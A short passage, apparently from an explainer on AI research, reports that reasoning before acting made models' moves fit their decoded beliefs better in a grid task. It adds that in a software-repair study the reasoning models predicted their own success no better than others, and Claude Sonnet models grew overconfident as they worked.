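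Reasoning before acting seems to help, but there is limited evidence that it does so by making choices more consistent with predictions. In the grid, the same model's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better after it had reasoned. GPT-6.1 Sol also acted correctly on correct facts more often than the fast systems, though reasoning isn't the only difference between them. Reasoning doesn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair faults in real software and state their chance of success after every step. The models that reasoned were no better at predicting their success than the others, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked.
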